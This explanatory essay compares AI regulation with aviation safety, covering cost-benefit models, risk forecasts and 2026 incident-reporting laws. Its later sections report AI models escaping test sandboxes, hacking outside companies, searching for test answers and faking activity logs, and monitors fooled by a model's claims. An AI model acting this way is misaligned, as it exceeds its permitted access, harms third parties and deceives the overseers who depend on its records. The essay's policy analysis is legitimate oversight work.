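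Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. None of these results includes the welfare of future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

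Jones compares these sums with the roughly 4 percent of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that a country can bear such a cost, but Jones acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

The model's weakest input is the amount of risk that safety spending would remove. In Jones's baseline, spending $1 billion a year for ten years would remove about one eight-thousandth of the risk. The break-even example assumed that the same spending would remove half. Neither figure comes from data, and the model doesn't include what the government should buy.

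### Are the probabilities invented?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a skeptic. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do. Another is to rely on a well-understood theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and observations of thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar events nor a reliable theory.

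A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout a career without anyone detecting it from the scores.

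Forecasts differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

In Jones's model, whether spending is justified depends on which group's estimate is used. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24 percent. Spread evenly up to 2100, the AI experts' median is about 0.4 percent a decade, which would justify spending more than 5 percent of GDP a year. The forecasting specialists' median is about 0.05 percent, which would justify spending nothing.

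The same gap hardly matters for a cheap and effective rule. If a rule cost $1 billion a year and halved the chance of an event that would kill all 340 million or so Americans, it would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 2.3 million. The forecasting specialists' median is more than 100 times higher. But with so many lives at stake, almost any rule passes this break-even test if its supporters may assume that it works, so the test can't help officials choose between rules.

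Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a democratic government has to justify a restriction to the people who bear it, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor justification. This is a strong objection to banning a product but a much weaker one to asking a company to report its test results. Uncertainty also doesn't show that the risk is low, which a decision to do nothing would have to assume. In a *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari noted the huge uncertainty in Jones's inputs but advised against abandoning important problems for lack of data.

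### Waiting for evidence, or producing it

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence is strong for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but for some future risks it consists of models, laboratory studies and theory. Their report doesn't recommend a policy.

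Casper and colleagues argue that insisting on strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for AI companies or taken their money. Earlier industries used calls for more research to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change.

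Like lists of crashes that changed aviation, that history leaves out the false alarms. The argument about who holds the information is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often past alarms were right.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what companies may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use of a model, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer complaints about the burden by pointing out that leading companies have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding proposals.

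This position is closer to that of their opponents than it first appears. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". But Bommasani and colleagues also wanted incident reporting, monitoring and testing. Casper and colleagues objected that the article gave regulators no particular role in these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence, because the existing evidence is so limited.

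Experience in aviation offers some support for rules of this kind. Flight recorders have revealed hazards that nobody could have valued in advance, and AI incident reports might do the same. But collecting data does not ensure that regulators will use them. The FAA had ample data before the 2025 collision over Washington and did not act on them.

One remedy is to decide in advance how to respond to particular findings. For example, a government might decide that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must add specified safeguards before releasing it. People can support such a rule even if they disagree about whether a model will ever have that ability.

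### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would focus mainly on limiting harm, whatever its source. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a model often has too little information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be used for marketing or fraud, but the model receives only the request to write it. They would therefore rely more on email filters, secure software and screening of the materials needed for biological weapons. These defenses also work against criminals who don't use AI.

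They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation requires that a few companies never lose control of their models, and it leaves many users dependent on the same systems, with the same flaws. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns against "the false comfort of prediction".

The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling some products. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an intervention becomes more extraordinary as it restricts activity before any harm has been shown, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their tools, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They do not rule out such measures but would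 require a stronger justification for them. They put voluntary testing before release low on this scale, since it could give defenders time to prepare.

A government that pursues resilience must still guess at probabilities, because it has to divide limited money between biological defenses and computer security. It can choose measures that would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be small, so that a wrong guess matters less. But some resilience policies could increase the danger if the larger fears proved correct. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing models openly because it spreads defensive tools, but they acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

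### When a rule makes things worse

Early rules can lock in the wrong remedy, as the aviation rule on sealed cargo holds did. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar danger in AI laws that label a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to decide claims, which could seriously harm customers, or merely to turn scanned forms into text. New uses may not fit the categories. But rules written after a disaster can also lock in the wrong remedy, as the 1,500-hour requirement for airline copilots shows.

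A rule can also delay useful technology, and its cost should include that loss. If the illustrative $1 billion rule also held up medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a year, its yearly cost would rise to $14.7 billion and its break-even chance from 0.15 percent to about 2.1 percent. Jones found in earlier work that if AI greatly lowered death rates from other causes, people might rationally accept a fairly large risk of catastrophe for that benefit. Such benefits are as uncertain as the dangers, so skeptics of AI rules have no firmer numbers than supporters do.

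A rule may also move a risk elsewhere, as a child-seat requirement would move some infants from airplanes to cars. Restrictions on well-known AI companies could push users toward models with weaker safeguards. Strict limits on models' answers about software flaws could deprive defenders of help while attackers train their own models.

Suppose a rule removed 50 percent of the original risk but created new risk equal to 40 percent of the original. The net reduction would be 10 percent, and the break-even chance would rise to 0.73 percent. If the rule created more risk than it removed, no probability of disaster could justify it, and a higher probability would make the rule more harmful. The FAA could at least use data on highway deaths and ticket prices to estimate diversion to driving. Regulators have little comparable data on where AI users would go.

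### Where the aviation comparison breaks

Waiting for accidents is a tolerable way to regulate only if each accident is limited and people can learn from it afterward. Even the worst airline accident kills only the people on one or two aircraft and perhaps some on the ground. After TWA 800, airlines kept flying while engineers worked out a remedy. An AI disaster might kill far more people or cripple the institutions that would have to respond, and if it killed everyone, no one would be left to write new rules.

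Regulators could also find it harder to stop the damage from an AI model than from an aircraft. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 on the day of its second battery failure. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI researchers can't yet calculate the chance of a failure they have never seen, because they don't understand well how models work internally and models sometimes gain new abilities unpredictably.

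Many AI accidents will resemble aviation accidents. A faulty driving system or bad medical advice can kill people, but people can still investigate the failure and fix it afterward. Regulators can learn from such cases much as the FAA learns from crashes. It is harder to say whether small accidents would give warning of the largest ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that small accidents would usually come before a catastrophe. Organizations tend to try a new system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that dangerously misread its instructions should fail early. But a system that behaved well until it had more power would pass those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and treat it as an engineering problem that better detection can manage. If detection failed, regulators could not count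 on a small accident coming first.

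## Are AI rules following harm or preceding it?

By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws about AI catastrophes, although none had happened. Other AI laws followed deaths, as many aviation rules did. Governments also faced intermediate cases in 2026, when AI models broke into real companies' computers during tests, with no reported deaths.

### Laws written before a catastrophe

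The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Legislators first wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose, then added duties for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

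An incident is serious if it leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, but those rules are separate and include their own reporting duty.

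Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.

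Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
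- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it to resemble California's law. Both laws define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but New York allows much less time to report an incident. The state is also creating an enforcement office funded by fees on developers. In mid-2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

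| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Act | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Enacted in 2026 |

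All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Federal officials have tried to limit such state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national policy and fewer "onerous and excessive" state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so opponents need Congress or the courts to override it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the states' requirements into federal law and override the state versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

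The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that a court could strike down the federal rules but leave the ban on state rules in place, so companies would have to follow neither. As of September 2026, there was no comprehensive federal AI law.

### Laws that followed deaths

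Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida had died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In April 2025 a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. Both families sued, and a parent of each boy testified in the US Senate that September.

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law came 20 months after the first of these deaths, about as long as Congress took to pass its laws after the Colgan and 737 MAX crashes.

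SB 53 would not have helped these teenagers, because a catastrophic risk under that law involves more than 50 people in a single incident. A chatbot could contribute to many deaths in separate incidents without meeting that threshold.

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Such lawsuits let states act without waiting for a new AI law, but they usually come after someone has been hurt.

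### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own work.

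Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three break-ins from its own tests. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly.

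In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that a Google model had done the same to three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

These events were real intrusions for the companies affected, but they were also precursors. They showed that a model could leave a test and attack outsiders without anyone telling it to, and a more capable model might do more damage.

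California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. An official from Cal OES told legislators on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had reported an injury or damage near $1 billion, so only the law's category on deception could have applied.

KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that some of the models had faked parts of their activity logs. It is harder to tell whether the faked logs showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that a developer can't judge this with confidence.

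SB 53 was written before a catastrophe, but most of its incident reports are due only after someone has been hurt. A similar aviation law would make airlines report crashes but few near misses.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. The Institute for Law & AI explains that "serious harm to property" in the AI Act appears to mean damage to physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

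OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its models flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. One voluntary report is therefore weak evidence that the EU's system works.

### How officials responded

The break-ins quickly led to investigations. In early August, 15 states led by Iowa demanded information from OpenAI. They also told the company to stop the testing that had led to the hack until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records but received little.

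Newsom also announced a program to strengthen the state's defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks. His Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a case like Hugging Face. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

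Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. But the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have given the state an independent view of OpenAI's testing before the break-in.

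OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the break-in it asked California to extend the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might still be necessary.

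The near misses led governments to investigate and propose changes, but by November California had not passed a stronger reporting law. It's too early to call this neglect, because the state's legislature ended its session on August 31, three weeks after the hearing, and even the Washington collision had not yet led to a law on ADS-B In.

### Washington acted on a capability

The federal government intervened before any of these break-ins became public. In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order required national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Under that system, the government could get access to models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

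On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as hoping that this would not become "the long-term default".

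The stated concern behind the restrictions was what these models could do. No publicly known attack by the models had prompted the restrictions. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated computer system, and it had succeeded. A government that restricts a product because of a demonstrated ability acts earlier than the FAA did with the 787, which it grounded only after two batteries had failed.

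Security may not have been the only motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it had been feuding with over military uses of Claude. The later limits on GPT-5.6 count against that explanation, since OpenAI was not part of the feud, but they don't rule it out in Anthropic's case.

The government moved so fast partly because it skipped the usual rulemaking steps. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't check which abilities would lead the government to hold back a model or whether it treats companies equally.

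The restrictions also did not address the danger that surfaced in July, because they limited who could use a finished model, while the break-ins happened during companies' own tests. OpenAI's models were escaping from their test environment during the same weeks that the government was limiting the release of GPT-5.6, a version of which took part in the attack.

### Investigation by invitation

No AI investigator has powers like the NTSB's. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI confined them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An NTSB investigation under the same limits could have described how the Washington collision happened but not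 why the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR broader access, including to employees and to records from before and after its four incidents. The investigation still depends on Anthropic's consent. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California let Cal OES demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish what it finds. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

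AI companies do share some warnings privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in their most advanced models. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety.

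Like CAST, the Forum brings competitors together in confidence, but it has no government co-chair. The agreement covers sharing information. It doesn't commit members to adopt common remedies, as CAST's members do, or set up a group to track whether they have. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, four leading AI companies had also weakened or dropped voluntary commitments to pause development as their models approached certain dangers.

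Public databases, by contrast, are open to anyone, but companies don't have to contribute to them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Like the press coverage Cobb and Primo relied on, it can include only what journalists hear about. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the Commission wants its own reports on high-risk systems to match the OECD's categories where possible, which would make the records easier to combine. Unlike CAST, these databases have no confidential company data and no members who can carry out a fix.

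California's reports will add little to the public record at first. Cal OES must keep them confidential and publish only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027. The law lets the agency share reports with other government bodies but doesn't provide for warning other developers who might have the same weakness.

### Counting AI precursors

To count precursors, regulators would need to define them without reference to harm. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report every case in which a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. Such events are easier to recognize than a "materially increased" risk, much as an airline can count TCAS alerts without deciding how close each came to disaster.

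Companies would also have to look for these events consistently. Anthropic missed its January incident for about seven months and found it only while gathering records for METR. If one company searches every record and another searches none, the careful company will appear more dangerous. Aviation partly avoids this problem by running the same checks on data from many airlines. The Institute for Law & AI also suggests an aviation-style "safe harbor" from penalties for AI companies in Europe that report incidents.

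An incident count means little without a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights in aviation. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six test runs.

6 / 141,000 ≈ 1 in 23,500

A later search covered about 481 million records of many kinds and confirmed seven runs in all.

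7 / 481 million ≈ 1 in 69 million

The two rates differ almost 3,000-fold, although they cover nearly the same events. The first is closer to the risk in a poorly isolated hacking test, but neither measures the risk in ordinary use, where models have safeguards that Anthropic had removed for the tests. A regulator comparing companies would need them to report the same kinds of activity, perhaps the hours models spent working with internet access and without a person approving each step.

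AI records also have a weakness that flight data lack, because the model under investigation writes some of them. OpenAI's models faked parts of their logs. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the company's most worrying incident because the monitors also accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. A reliable count would need evidence that the model can't alter, such as separately stored records of its network traffic.
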